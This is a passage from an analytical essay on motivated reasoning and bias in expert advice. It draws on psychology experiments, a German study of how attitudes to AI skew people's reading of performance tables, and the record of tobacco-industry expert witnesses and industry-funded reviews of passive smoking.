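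*Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs* (Crès and Tvede, 2018) supports this position with a proof. It adds two people to Ann and Bill's oil bet: Cai, who shares Ann's belief and will be short of money if oil is cheap, and Djal, who shares Bill's and will be short if it is expensive. Ann can insure Cai, and Bill can insure Djal. A regulator should allow each trade, because the two parties to it have the same belief, and should also allow both trades together. But together they leave each person with the same money as if Ann had bet against Bill, and Cai and Djal had insured each other. Crès and Tvede argue that a regulator who allows this second pair of trades should not object if Cai and Djal then drop out, which leaves only the bet.

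The last step is open to doubt. While Cai and Djal were involved, Ann and Bill were taking on risk that somebody needed to be rid of. Without Cai and Djal, taking on that risk protects nobody. But even if the proof fails, Duffie's basic point is a strong one for people who are staking their own money. A similar point applies in politics, where the voters who chose a two-thirds rule for contradictory reasons still chose it, and Mongin accepts that such spurious agreement does not undermine the people's right to decide.

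The reply is weaker when the people who agree will not bear the consequences. Gilboa and colleagues think the case for restricting bets is especially strong for retirement funds, which could lose other people's savings. Advisers are even further from betting their own money, and a government consults them to find out what is true. Contradictions between their forecasts therefore matter in a way that differences in taste do not, because at least one of the forecasts must be wrong.

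The government could leave the two sectors to their bargain if the fishery bought the dam with its own money and nobody else depended on the bay. But if taxpayers are paying for it, the government needs to find out how warm the sea will get.

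## Experiments on whether people fit facts to conclusions

The minister suspects that an economist who wants a railway will come to believe whatever makes a railway look sensible. That suspicion is reasonable only if people's beliefs about the facts shift to support a recommendation they already favour. Some of the best-known experiments on motivated reasoning show only that people are slow to accept what they don't want to hear.

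Decision Science News describes two experiments by Ditto and Lopez (1992). In the first, volunteers believed they were taking a test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see if it turned green. Some thought green would mean they had the deficiency, and others thought it would mean they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Volunteers who were hoping for green waited much longer before accepting the result. In the second, volunteers judged a student by turning over cards with mostly damning information. Those who liked the student kept turning cards in search of something nice to say, while those who disliked the student soon stopped.

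An adviser who behaves like this will accept a convenient forecast quickly and send an inconvenient one back for checking. But the experiments studied when people stop examining evidence, and the volunteers weren't recommending anything, so the results don't show people changing their premises to suit a recommendation.

### Facts that follow a moral verdict

Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, surveyed more than 1,500 people about the death penalty, embryonic stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching teenagers about condoms. They asked whether each was right or wrong regardless of its consequences, and then what consequences people expected. Few people held views such as that executions are wrong but deter murder, although such views are consistent. On all four issues, the more immoral people thought a policy was, the more harm and the less benefit they expected from it.

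The survey can't show which belief came first, since people may condemn the death penalty *because* they think it doesn't work. So Liu and Ditto had other participants read one of two essays, arguing either that the death penalty is right in itself or that it is wrong in itself. Neither essay mentioned the penalty's effects, but the essays changed readers' factual beliefs as well as their moral views. People who read the essay against the death penalty became more inclined to think that the state would execute innocent people and that executions would not prevent crime. The other essay had the opposite effect. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto suggest in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity* that gut moral reactions are hard to change, so people adjust their beliefs about costs and benefits instead.

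This is the kind of evidence the minister needs. The essay changed the verdict, and the factual premises followed without any new facts.

A related tendency is belief overkill, in which people come to think that every consideration favours their side. The political scientist Robert Jervis used the term for disputes such as the one over banning nuclear tests, in which supporters of a ban tended to believe that tests were a serious medical danger, would not improve weapons much and caused international tension. Opponents tended to reject all three claims, although the health risks of a test are unconnected to its military value.

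Baron (2009), in *Belief-Overkill in Political Judgments*, measured the effect in 171 people shortly after the 2004 US election. Each participant compared 36 pairs of imaginary candidates who differed on one moral issue, such as abortion, and one other issue, such as inheritance tax. Participants said which candidate they preferred and which candidate each issue favoured. Baron tested whether people who liked a candidate's position on abortion, for example, also judged that candidate's tax policy more favourably than they judged the same policy in other pairs.

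It did, but only slightly. On a scale from −2 to 2, a one-point difference in how people rated the moral issue moved their rating of the other issue by 0.094 points. The effect in the opposite direction was 0.011 points. Many participants showed no overkill. After Baron allowed for how quickly participants answered, those who rarely admitted that the two issues pointed to different candidates showed the most overkill.

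### A verdict in the making

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, examined how people judged premises while still making up their minds. They gave 54 students an invented libel case in which a software company called Quest went bankrupt after an investor named Smith criticised it on an internet bulletin board. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether Smith's message was well founded, whether it caused the bankruptcy, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't.

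The students had already rated the same points in unrelated contexts, where their opinion on one barely predicted their opinion on another. After reading the case, they split almost evenly on the verdict, but most were very confident. Those who found for Quest now leaned towards Quest on all six points, and those who found for Smith leaned towards Smith. On a scale from −5 to 5, the average gap between the two groups grew from about 0.6 to 3.

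Holyoak and Simon told some of the students to delay their decision until another judge had ruled in a related case. When these students rated the arguments while waiting, their opinions had already shifted about as far as they ever would, so the shift wasn't just an attempt to defend a verdict they had announced. A follow-up, *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, found that when people changed their preferred verdict, their view of the facts changed to match.

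In another experiment, 64 students read the same case with different accounts of Smith's past. When Smith had a history of harming companies, 78% found for Quest, compared with 28% when Smith had a history of constructive criticism. Students who read about the bad history were also more likely to think that the message was unfounded and that it had ruined Quest. The first inference is sensible, because someone who has libelled companies before may well have done so again. The second is harder to defend, since Smith's character has little to do with whether the message or bad management ruined the company. Simon (2004) later wrote that all the other inferences had shifted too, but the differences on free speech and the newspaper comparison, where Smith's past was plainly irrelevant, were small enough to be chance.

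These students had no stake in the case. Their premises moved towards a conclusion simply because people like their beliefs to fit together. An economist who leans towards the railway for honest reasons may also end up with suspiciously tidy arguments, so tidiness alone is poor evidence of a motive.

The experiment is also hard to apply to the two economists because all the students read the same arguments, and those who reached the same verdict came to accept the same premises. If economists behaved like this, two supporters of the railway should end up sharing a forecast. Contradictory forecasts are easier to explain if the economists started with different evidence. In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, Little models people who want to be accurate about everything but also want a particular answer on a few core questions. They may distort other beliefs to protect the core ones. An economist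 with figures showing growth and another with figures showing decline could both keep supporting the railway by distorting different beliefs, though no experiment described here tested such a pair.

Holyoak and Simon also asked 19 students to recall the ratings they had given two weeks earlier, before they saw the case. Those who had since found for Smith remembered their earlier ratings as more favourable to Smith than they were. The group was too small for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that the minister should read an economist's old reports instead of asking what the economist used to think.

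### Are experts exempt?

Kahan (2016) argues in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* that intelligence does not protect people from politically motivated reasoning, which he defines as giving evidence more or less weight depending on whether it supports the position of one's own group. In one experiment, people took a short reasoning test and were then told either that those who accept climate change score higher on it or that those who doubt it do. They thought better of the test when told that their own side scored higher, and this effect was strongest among people who had scored well themselves. In another experiment, people who were good with numbers read data on gun control more accurately than others did, but only when the correct reading suited their politics.

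Kahan thinks this can be rational for the individual. One voter's opinion about the climate has almost no effect on the climate, but the voter can lose friends by holding an opinion they reject. Experts are in a different position, because a government may act on their advice and colleagues may notice their mistakes.

To test whether professional training reduces motivated reasoning, Kahan and colleagues asked judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public to interpret ambiguous laws. They varied the details of each case so that people with different values would want different answers. The public and the law students divided according to their values, while the judges and lawyers largely agreed with one another. But the judges and lawyers were as divided as everyone else about the risks of climate change and legal marijuana.

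Kahan suggests that scientists may reason well inside their own field but like other partisans outside it. This matters for policy advice, which usually draws on several fields. A transport economist who forecasts a region's population is doing demography, and the habits that prevent errors in costing a railway may not help there.

Even in their own field, training may not stop experts from fitting facts to conclusions when their reputations depend on a particular claim. In a 1993 experiment that Kahan describes, Koehler sent an invented study of extrasensory perception to scientists who actively defended or debunked parapsychology. Half received a version that found evidence for extrasensory perception, and half received a version that found none. The scientists thought the methods were better when the result agreed with their own position.

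Kahan found few studies of scientists, and their results were equivocal. Scientists' views on contested risks do correlate with their politics, but much less than the public's do. Politicians, who make the decisions, may be harder to debias than the public (Christensen and Moynihan 2020).

*Expert Disagreement* (Sandman, 2017) also offers informal evidence, from a risk communication consultant. When the US Congress was considering a replacement for the country's main health insurance law in 2017, Sandman noticed that experts who worried about poor people losing coverage tended to expect small savings, while those who wanted the savings expected fewer people to lose coverage. Hardly anyone predicted both large savings and large losses of coverage. Sandman also used to ask clients' experts for their opponents' best arguments, and surprisingly often they seemed to find the question unfair, even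 in private. This looks a lot like belief overkill, although it is Sandman's impression from a long career, without a control group.

### How an unbiased person can look biased

Many of these results could come from what people already believed instead of what they wanted, a problem Hutmacher and colleagues call observational equivalence. In 2019, Druckman and McGrath made this objection to research on climate opinion, where trust in sources matters too. Someone who dismisses a report on global warming may not want it to be true, or may sincerely doubt that its authors are reliable.

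Suppose two people each think there is an even chance that a source is good. A good source is right 90% of the time, and a bad one is right half the time. The source reports that a certain policy doesn't work. The first person was 80% sure that it does, so the probability of hearing this report from a good source was

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

If the source was bad, the report had a probability of 0.5. The first person should now think there is a 34% chance that the source is good (0.26 ÷ 0.76). The second person was 80% sure that the policy does not work. For this person, the report had a probability of 0.74 if the source was good, so trust in the source should rise to 60%. Neither has reasoned badly, but they now disagree about the quality of the same source.

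The same reasoning casts doubt on the parapsychology experiment. A scientist with very good reason to think extrasensory perception doesn't exist should suspect an error in any study that finds it. Edwards and Smith (1996) set out to explain why people look harder at arguments that clash with their beliefs, but this too can be a sensible use of limited time. The doubt extends even to the saliva test, since most people have good reason to think they are healthy.

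Tappin, Pennycook and Rand pointed out in 2020 that randomly assigning which evidence people read often doesn't solve the problem. Experimenters can't randomly assign people's politics, and conservatives and liberals start with different beliefs.

Andrew Little's 2024 paper on distinguishing motivated reasoning from Bayesian updating goes further. If a wish affects all of a person's beliefs in the same way, the person may be impossible to tell apart from an unbiased one with a different starting point. Imagine that wanting a claim to be true multiplies the odds someone gives it by three. After seeing some evidence, that person's odds will be

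fair starting odds × 3 × likelihood ratio

A person whose wish for a claim to be true triples their odds on it will reach the same answer, whatever the evidence, as an unbiased person whose starting odds were three times as high. A researcher who measures beliefs before and after people see the evidence can't tell the two apart, because the wish had already raised the first measurement.

Motivated reasoning is easier to detect if what people want to believe affects their reasoning only when new evidence arrives. Hemesath and Tepe (2025) explain in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* that, in that case, Little's model predicts people will sometimes reject an unwelcome piece of evidence completely.

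### Designs that get round the objection

The death penalty essays largely avoid this problem. Liu and Ditto changed people's moral views directly, using essays that contained nothing about whether executions work, so readers had no evidence on that point to weigh differently. Readers might still have assumed that an author with strong moral arguments had good practical ones too, which would be a generous inference rather than wishful thinking.

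The economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment that removes the effect of prior beliefs. Participants first answered a factual question with a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their number. The message came from either a source that always told the truth or one that always lied, and participants had to judge which.

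In the earlier example, each person changed how much they trusted the source according to how likely they thought its report was to be true. Thaler's participants had no such reason to change their trust, because by their own account "higher" and "lower" were equally likely. An honest source and a lying one were therefore equally likely to send either message, and an unbiased person should have learned nothing about the source from it. Yet participants put more trust in messages that suited their political party, on subjects including crime, immigration, gun laws and climate change. Different starting beliefs can't explain this, provided that the participants reported their beliefs accurately.

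In *Motivated Political Reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck ran an experiment with 1,500 Americans to test whether moral values change factual beliefs. They preregistered it, which means they published their plan before collecting the data. They found that values did affect beliefs, contrary to what a standard Bayesian model predicts, and that the effect depended on people's political leanings. But participants didn't distort their beliefs when they had a financial reason to.

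That last result is some evidence against the assumption that money biases people more than any other stake. People may find it easier to deceive themselves for their values than for money. But a payment in an online experiment is much smaller than a consultant's income, and the participants haven't spent years working with a client who hopes for a certain answer.

Money can also reduce bias if it rewards accuracy. Kahan describes an experiment in which Khanna and Sood paid people for reading gun control data correctly, and the payment led those who were good with numbers to give fewer politically convenient answers. Kahan adds that ordinary citizens earn nothing by being right about gun control. An adviser might earn something by being right if the client checks old forecasts before rehiring them.

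### Germans judge the performance of AI

Hemesath and Tepe ran two preregistered experiments with 1,692 and 2,464 German adults. Participants saw a small table of results and had to say which of two options had done better. In one table, 348 people were satisfied with how clerks had handled their parking permits and 98 were not. For an AI system, the figures were 202 and 41. The AI did better, with 83% satisfied against 78%, but someone who looked only at the number of satisfied people would choose the clerks. Other participants saw a table in which the clerks did better, and some saw the same numbers with the neutral labels "Municipality A" and "Municipality B".

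When the table had neutral labels, people's attitudes to AI made no difference to their answers. When it mentioned AI, people whose attitudes strongly favoured the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than people who saw the neutral version, and people whose attitudes strongly opposed that answer were more than 20 points less likely. The pattern was similar for the safety of self-driving cars. For predicting whether prisoners would reoffend, only unwelcome results had an effect.

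Hemesath and Tepe also asked whether the government should regulate AI more strictly, which is closer to a recommendation than a general attitude is. The Germans' views on regulation affected their reading of the figures much less than their feelings about AI did. The effect was clear only in the prison example, where people were up to 15 points less likely to choose a correct answer that didn't suit their view on regulation. But the study measured policy views with a single question, and a different question about who should be responsible for judging AI produced stronger effects.

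The neutral labels show that people weren't simply bad at arithmetic, but they don't rule out honest differences in belief. The attitude questionnaire covered both feelings, such as finding AI sinister, and beliefs, such as that AI makes errors. Someone with good reason to think that AI makes errors might doubt a single table that suggests otherwise. Hemesath and Tepe acknowledge that people may treat such a table as evidence of uncertain quality, and propose varying its stated source.

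### How large the effect is

A 2019 meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments on whether people judge the same information more favourably when it suits their politics. The average correlation was about 0.25, so political convenience accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in people's judgements. Baron and Jost objected that the experiments didn't represent real-world political judgement. Ditto (2019) replied that how, when and in whom bias appears depends heavily on context. Some of the correlation probably reflects honest differences in prior belief, since few designs exclude them as carefully as Thaler's did.

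The context may explain why the other results vary so much. The effect Baron found was under a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and involved familiar issues on which people had settled opinions. The 20-point effect in Germany came from a confusing table. In the parking example only 52% of people chose the correct answer, barely better than guessing, so even a mild preference could determine many of their answers. Bias of this size is more likely to change a close judgement than a clear one, so it could affect a twenty-year population forecast much more than a figure for last year's ticket sales.

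None of these figures can replace the 0.2 that the minister used as the starting probability of a motive, because an average effect doesn't show how many people are biased. A 20-point drop in correct answers might mean that everyone became somewhat less accurate, or that one person in five gave the answer they wanted while the rest were unaffected. The minister needs to know how often advisers settle on a recommendation before they look at the evidence, and advisers' records are more useful for estimating that than average results from students or survey respondents.

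## Experts who testified and wrote for cigarette makers

The experts who worked for American cigarette companies left a fuller record than most advisers, whose records are too thin to show when they settled on a recommendation. Many of these experts testified under oath in several trials, and the companies eventually had to release internal papers, including memos in which their lawyers discussed which experts to use.

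Smokers with cancer and other diseases, or their surviving relatives, have been suing cigarette makers since at least the 1960s, often alleging that the companies hid the danger. *Everyone knew but no one had proof* (Proctor 2006) describes two defences that historians have helped the companies make. The common knowledge defence is that everyone always knew cigarettes were harmful. The open controversy defence is that doctors still had honest doubts long after the 1950s, so the companies were right to say that nobody had proved the harm.

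Each defence answers a different accusation. If smokers already knew the danger, a company that failed to warn them withheld nothing they needed, and they are to blame for their own illness. If the science was unsettled, a company that said the hazard was unproven was not lying. Historians don't tell a jury how to decide, but everyone who testified for either defence was supporting the same outcome, that the company should not have to pay.

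According to The Nation's *Big Tobacco and the Historians*, cigarette companies used to argue that scientists disagreed about whether smoking causes cancer, then gave this up and argued something like the opposite, that everybody knew it did. They reversed their premise but kept their conclusion, which is the sign of bias that Lewis looked for. This means little in a defendant, since nobody expects a company to argue for paying damages, but it would mean more in an expert.

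### How the historians worked

Louis Kyriakoudes, a historian who testifies for smokers, studied the testimony of 18 historians who appeared for cigarette makers in 27 trials, most of them between 1997 and 2003. He recorded each historian's opinion, methods and evidence, and searched the industry's released papers for memos by the lawyers who recruited the historians.

The historians searched newspapers, films, schoolbooks and opinion polls for warnings about smoking. They did not consult the companies' archives, explaining that they were studying only what the public could have seen. Most gave little weight to cigarette advertising. A former research assistant told The Nation about finding advertisements that made smoking look glamorous, but said the historian in charge wanted only articles that said it was unhealthy. Kyriakoudes concluded that the historians had described a past in which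 the tobacco industry "all but ceases to exist."

Much of the historians' material came from lawyers for the cigarette companies. In 1984 the companies' law firms set up a committee to develop witnesses. The committee organised searches for warnings about smoking in newspapers, novels and popular songs, and one firm put the results into a database for future witnesses. The historians might therefore have agreed even if none was biased, much as Wimsatt's biologists agreed because their models shared assumptions. If all eighteen drew on the same collection of clippings, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if they had searched separately.

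The historian Ramses Delafontaine counted 50 historians in more than 314 American tobacco trials, a figure that Callard (2015) cites in *The 'common knowledge' of Quebecers*. The total includes the few who testified for smokers.

Callard was able to check one of these collections of clippings. Two historians testified for the companies in a Quebec trial from 2012 to 2014, and the court made them hand over the material they had relied on. One of them testified that the students who gathered it were told to leave out tobacco advertising, but the students had copied almost everything that mentioned tobacco. Callard sorted 9,765 items from four French-language newspapers, printed between 1950 and 1989. Of these, 36% were cigarette advertisements and 29% were items that mentioned health. Health items became the majority only after 1985.

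Callard belongs to an anti-smoking organisation and sorted the clippings alone, so some of the classifications are debatable. But cigarette advertisements are easy to recognise, and other researchers can check the work because the clippings and index are public.

### Can everyone know what nobody has proved?

The two defences are compatible, even though they sound contradictory. A belief can be common, and even correct, before scientists have the evidence to establish it. People were calling cigarettes "coffin nails" long before the large studies of lung cancer in the 1950s.

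Joan Hoff and Glenn May, who both testified for the cigarette companies, gave conflicting accounts of how common knowledge relates to scientific proof. Hoff testified that common knowledge is sometimes ahead of science, and gave the example of chicken soup, which people ate for colds long before any study suggested that it helped. May testified that it takes a while to convince scientists, and that their knowledge then passes into common knowledge. Hoff's account allows for a time when everybody knew but nobody had proof, which May's rules out because the proof comes first.

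Whether the defences conflict depends on how much each one claims. If "everyone knew" means only that most people had heard a warning, and "no proof" means that some respected scientists were unconvinced, both were true in the mid-1950s. But this version gives a company little protection, because someone who has heard a warning, and has also heard that experts dispute it, has not clearly accepted a known risk. To blame smokers, the company has to argue that they believed the warning and had good reason to. Since the company employed scientists, it is then hard to see why it didn't have good reason to believe the warning too.

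Many of the companies' witnesses have relied on a 1954 Gallup poll in which 90% of Americans said they had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer. KFF Health News' *Some Academics Quietly Take Side Jobs Helping Tobacco Companies In Court* reports that Gallup objected in 1998, and that its officials called one historian's use of the poll an "egregious error" because far fewer people believed in the link than had heard of the controversy. Kyriakoudes cites a 1966 survey in which 45% of smokers said either that cigarettes did not cause lung cancer or that they didn't know.

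The companies had also spent years telling the public that it was an open question whether smoking was deadly. The more people they persuaded, the fewer could have known that it was. So even where the two defences are logically compatible, evidence of public controversy over the dangers of smoking is also evidence that those dangers were not common knowledge.

The Quebec judge, Brian Riordan, reasoned that if the dangers were common knowledge, as the companies argued, the companies must have known about them too, and had sold cigarettes without warnings anyway. He also thought that the historians had measured only how much the newspapers wrote about smoking, which he called exposure rather than knowledge.

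*Epidemiological evidence in law* discusses a South Korean Supreme Court judgment that considered whether statistics about smokers can prove what caused one person's cancer. The court also held that the companies had warned smokers adequately, because the dangers were already well known. Everyone can know that smoking causes lung cancer without anyone being able to prove that it caused a particular case, so it is consistent to argue both points.

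### What lawyers may argue and witnesses may not

The companies' lawyers could use both defences even if they contradicted each other. Lawyers may plead in the alternative, that is, offer several defences that cannot all be true and ask to win on any one of them. A neighbour accused of breaking a borrowed lawnmower can argue that the loan never happened and that, if it did, the mower was already broken. The US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure expressly allow this. A defendant has to respond before all the evidence is in and may not yet know which defence it will support. The lawyer isn't swearing that either defence is true, and the person suing usually has to prove the case.

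Pleading in the alternative seems to make the companies' conclusion robust. They can argue that they owe nothing if the public knew of the danger, because smokers then took the risk knowingly, and also that they owe nothing if science had not established the danger, because they then had nothing to reveal. As with the railway, though, the argument holds only to the extent that these cases cover the possibilities.

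| | The public knew of the danger | The public did not know |
|---|---|---|
| **The companies had good evidence of it** | Common knowledge defence | Neither defence |
| **The companies had no good evidence of it** | Both defences | Open controversy defence |

Neither defence covers the case in which the companies had good evidence and the public did not know, which is what smokers who sue for concealment usually allege. The best place to look for evidence of this is the companies' internal papers, which the defence historians left out of their research. Kyriakoudes suggests they left the papers out because a historian who had read them would have had to answer questions about them in court.

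Witnesses cannot plead in the alternative as lawyers can, because they swear to tell the truth as they see it. A historian can honestly testify to a conditional claim, for example that *if* newspapers shaped what people believed, most people in a certain town would have heard of the danger by 1955. But a historian who testifies that the public knew is presenting that as a fact, and the lawyers' freedom to argue the opposite does not make the claim any more likely to be true.

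A company can call a separate witness for each defence, so that neither has to contradict themselves. Both may be sincere, but the jury should not count their support for the same side as two pieces of evidence for it. If they make the strong versions of their claims, at least one of them is probably wrong.

### Scientists whose employers changed their position

A cigarette company's defense that smokers knew the risks works only if they were also free to stop. In 1980 an employee of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, passed on a warning from Philip Morris's lawyers that nobody could defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. The companies denied for years that tobacco was addictive, then changed their position, so it is possible to test whether their experts changed theirs too.

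Mars and Ling (2008) compared what eight scientists said about addiction in court, four for the companies and four for smokers. Where they could, they read one transcript from before 13 October 1999, when Philip Morris publicly declared that smoking was addictive, and one from after. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* describes how the company had already told a Senate committee in October 1997 that smoking was addictive "under some definitions", and attributes the change of tactics to heavy losses in court and falling public opinion.

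Whether smoking counted as an addiction depended heavily on the definition. In 1964 an advisory committee to the US surgeon general called smoking a habit and not an addiction, using a 1957 World Health Organization definition that required addicts to be intoxicated by the drug. In 1988 the surgeon general used newer criteria and concluded that nicotine was addictive. Before October 1999, the companies' scientists often preferred the definition used in 1964. Sharon Boyse of British American Tobacco compared giving up smoking to giving up cakes and chocolate.

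Donald DeBethizy of RJ Reynolds, who denied in 1997 that nicotine was addictive, accepted in 2000 that it was, "with the definition that's commonly used today." Boyse became more favourable to the 1988 definition but still rejected the comparison with heroin. Before the change, Richard Carchman, a former Philip Morris research executive, had said that some people found it hard to quit but that nicotine might not be the reason. By 2000 Carchman accepted that nicotine could be part of it. Mars and Ling found no later transcript for the fourth scientist, John Robinson. Of the three they could compare before and after, only DeBethizy clearly reversed position.

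DeBethizy did not strictly contradict the earlier testimony either, because nicotine can be addictive by one definition and not by another. The choice of definition changed after the industry's public position did. New research probably does not explain the change, since Carchman answered "Nothing" when a lawyer asked what had changed scientifically about the addictiveness of smoking between 1994 and 2000.

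The smokers' four experts said the same thing before and after 1999, but their side never changed its position, so nobody knows whether they would have changed with it. Two of them had edited the surgeon general's 1988 report, which is better evidence in their favour because it shows that they held their view before these trials.

Mars and Ling also examined how the 1964 committee chose its definition. A surviving member recalled that most of the committee thought smoking was addictive, but that the pharmacologist Maurice Seevers convinced them they had to use the World Health Organization's terms. Seevers had called those terms "beyond salvage" in a 1962 paper. He had resigned as a consultant to the American Tobacco Company to join the committee and, according to a company memo, wanted the job back afterwards.

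Mars and Ling call the evidence for the industry's influence suggestive but not conclusive. They point out that Seevers may have doubted the case against smoking before working for the company, and that the company may have chosen Seevers for that reason. Seevers therefore may not have adopted the bad definition to please a client.

### Choosing experts who already agree

The doubt about Seevers applies to most of the companies' experts, because a company does not have to change anybody's mind if it can find people who already agree. The lawyers' memos show them selecting experts this way. Robert Sobel was the only historian they were consulting who had published a book on cigarettes, and in 1985 they considered him their best-prepared witness. They decided not to use him because some of the book's findings conflicted with their defence.

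Other historians withdrew on their own. Richard Abrams, an expert on relations between government and business, told The Nation that the companies' lawyers approached him in the 1990s. He was tentatively sympathetic to their position for the years after 1965, but wanted to see the companies' records before testifying about anything earlier. The lawyers refused, and Abrams turned the work down. A jury would have heard only from historians who accepted the lawyers' terms, and could not have known how many others had declined.

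Selection can therefore produce agreement among sincere witnesses, which the minister's earlier calculation left out. Suppose the minister now gives a 0.2 chance that both economists wanted the railway, a 0.2 chance that somebody picked them because they would support it, and a 0.6 chance of neither. (The explanations can overlap, but treating them as separate keeps the arithmetic simple.) Economists picked for their support are certain to agree.

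| Explanation | Probability at the outset | Chance of agreement | Product | Probability after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 33% |
| Selection | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 35% |
| Neither | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 32% |

The products add up to 0.57, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. There is now a 68% chance that the economists would certainly or almost certainly have agreed whatever the merits of the railway, which gives the minister good reason to discount their agreement. But the chance that they were reasoning towards a conclusion they wanted is only one in three, so the minister has poor grounds to accuse either of them of bias.

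The agreement is still weak evidence for the railway. Suppose, as before, that honest economists are twice as likely to agree on a good railway as on a bad one. The minister's confidence that the railway is right then rises from 0.5 to 0.55, compared with 0.59 when selection was ruled out.

In a lawsuit, a probability of 0.2 for selection is far too low, because each side chooses its own witnesses. If selection gets 0.9 and each of the other explanations gets 0.05, then once one side's witnesses agree, the chance that neither selection nor a motive explains their agreement is less than 2%. The number of witnesses does little to rule out selection. If only one historian in a hundred thought that the public had always known, a profession of 10,000 would still contain 100 such historians, twice the total in Delafontaine's count.

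Knowing what experts thought before they were hired helps show whether the job influenced their views or they were chosen for views they already held. DeBethizy's change of position looks more like an effect of the job, since a scientist chosen for sincere views has no reason to revise them when the employer does. The historians are harder to judge because most had never published on tobacco. In History News Network's *Should Historians Be Working for the Tobacco Industry?*, Proctor gives as examples Kenneth Ludmerer, best known for work on medical education, and a military historian who had studied the Cold War.

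The historians' own accounts of their reasons don't settle the matter. Michael Parrish told The Nation that the work paid up to $400 an hour and that love of the tobacco industry had nothing to do with it. But he had smoked for twenty years before quitting, and felt that smokers should take more personal responsibility. Ludmerer, who had earned about $500,000, said it was honourable to stand up for doing history properly, and claimed he had hoped the industry would lose.

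Sometimes the expert did little of the reasoning. Ludmerer testified that the companies' law firms had drafted one of the expert reports "to save me time", though it reflected Ludmerer's views. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* describes a more extreme case, in which the company wrote reports that appeared under the name of J J Boddewyn and the International Advertising Association. Any motivated reasoning in those reports would therefore be the company's rather than Boddewyn's.

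### Reviews of passive smoking

Trials are an extreme case because each side openly picks its witnesses, but readers expect review articles in medical journals to be impartial. In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995 and found that 39 (37%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful.

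Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 31 of the reviews, and 29 of those (94%) found no harm. Of the 75 reviews by other authors, 10 (13%) found no harm. The odds of finding no harm were therefore 29 to 2 for authors with ties and 10 to 65 for the rest, a ratio of about 94, or 88 after adjusting for other differences between the reviews. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 16 to 477, because only two reviews by authors with ties found harm. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported the odds ratio of 88 as meaning that authors with ties were 88 times more likely to find no harm, but they were only about seven times as likely.

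Differences in quality did not explain why some reviews found no harm. Barnes and Bero had two trained assessors score each article without knowing who had written it. The researchers then adjusted for the scores and for each article's topic, year and peer-review status. Industry ties were the only factor associated with finding no harm. About three-quarters of the articles had no statement of who paid for them, so a careful reader might have noticed nothing wrong.

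The companies may have paid people who already doubted that passive smoking was harmful, or their money may have changed how authors read the evidence. The study can't separate these explanations, and it measured only ties to tobacco, so it would have missed any bias among authors committed to reducing smoking. But a reader who knew that an author had industry ties could have predicted the conclusion with 94% accuracy without reading the article, so twenty-nine such reviews deserve little more weight than one.

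The pattern is weaker in medical research generally. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. As with passive smoking, standard measures of quality did not explain the difference. Sponsors can select questions instead of people, since even a well-run trial can give a good result if it tests the product against a weak competitor.

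Nutrition research offers a closer parallel. In 2013, Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues examined reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. In 10 of 12 cases, authors who reported no conflict of interest concluded that the drinks might cause it, while in 5 of 6 cases, authors with ties to the food industry concluded that there wasn't enough evidence. The numbers are small, but both groups had much the same research to review.

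### The smokers' experts are paid too

The companies can reply that smokers' lawyers also pay their experts well. Proctor told The Nation that testifying had brought in about $40,000 a year for twelve years, or about $480,000 in total, which is close to what Ludmerer earned. Kyriakoudes made $75,000 in one year from seven trials. A jury that dismissed testimony only because the expert was paid would have to dismiss the experts on both sides.

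The reply also applies to much of the research described here. Proctor and Kyriakoudes were testifying for smokers while they studied the historians on the other side, and both disclosed it. Their harshest judgements, such as Kyriakoudes's that the defence historians failed to meet basic professional standards, deserve some caution. Their case is stronger where it rests on evidence others can check, such as court transcripts and the lawyers' memos. Gallup's complaint about its own poll did not come from either side's witnesses.

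Smokers' lawyers also select their witnesses, so nobody should be impressed when those witnesses agree. In *Historical Testimony for the Government in US v. Philip Morris, et al*, Delafontaine (2018) asks whether two historians who testified for the American government kept to scholarly standards or slid into advocacy. Allan Brandt, a historian who testified for the government, had been reluctant to appear in court because he feared that people would dismiss the scholarship as advocacy.

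The number of experts on each side also does not show what historians in general think. The Nation counted forty who had testified for the companies and three who had testified against them. The companies had more money and had been recruiting experts systematically since the 1980s, while smokers' lawyers mostly worked alone. Testifying for smokers could also be unpleasant. The companies' lawyers questioned Proctor under oath for sixteen hours and demanded the manuscript of an unfinished book. After at least seven sessions of questioning in about a year, Kyriakoudes cut back to one or two trials a year.

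The two sides differ in ways unrelated to pay. Proctor and Kyriakoudes have published extensively on smoking, so other historians can criticise their work, and they list their court work on their CVs. According to KFF Health News, even the companies' most active witnesses have not published research on tobacco. Brandt had not found any company witnesses who would defend their claims about public awareness in an academic setting.

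Testimony that hurts the side paying for it is more informative, because neither the expert's pay nor how experts are selected would lead us to expect it. In Quebec, Justice Riordan relied on evidence from Proctor, the smokers' own expert, to set January 1980 as the date by which the public should have known about the risks of smoking. That date could weaken the claims of people who started smoking later.

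## Contradictory arguments against climate policy

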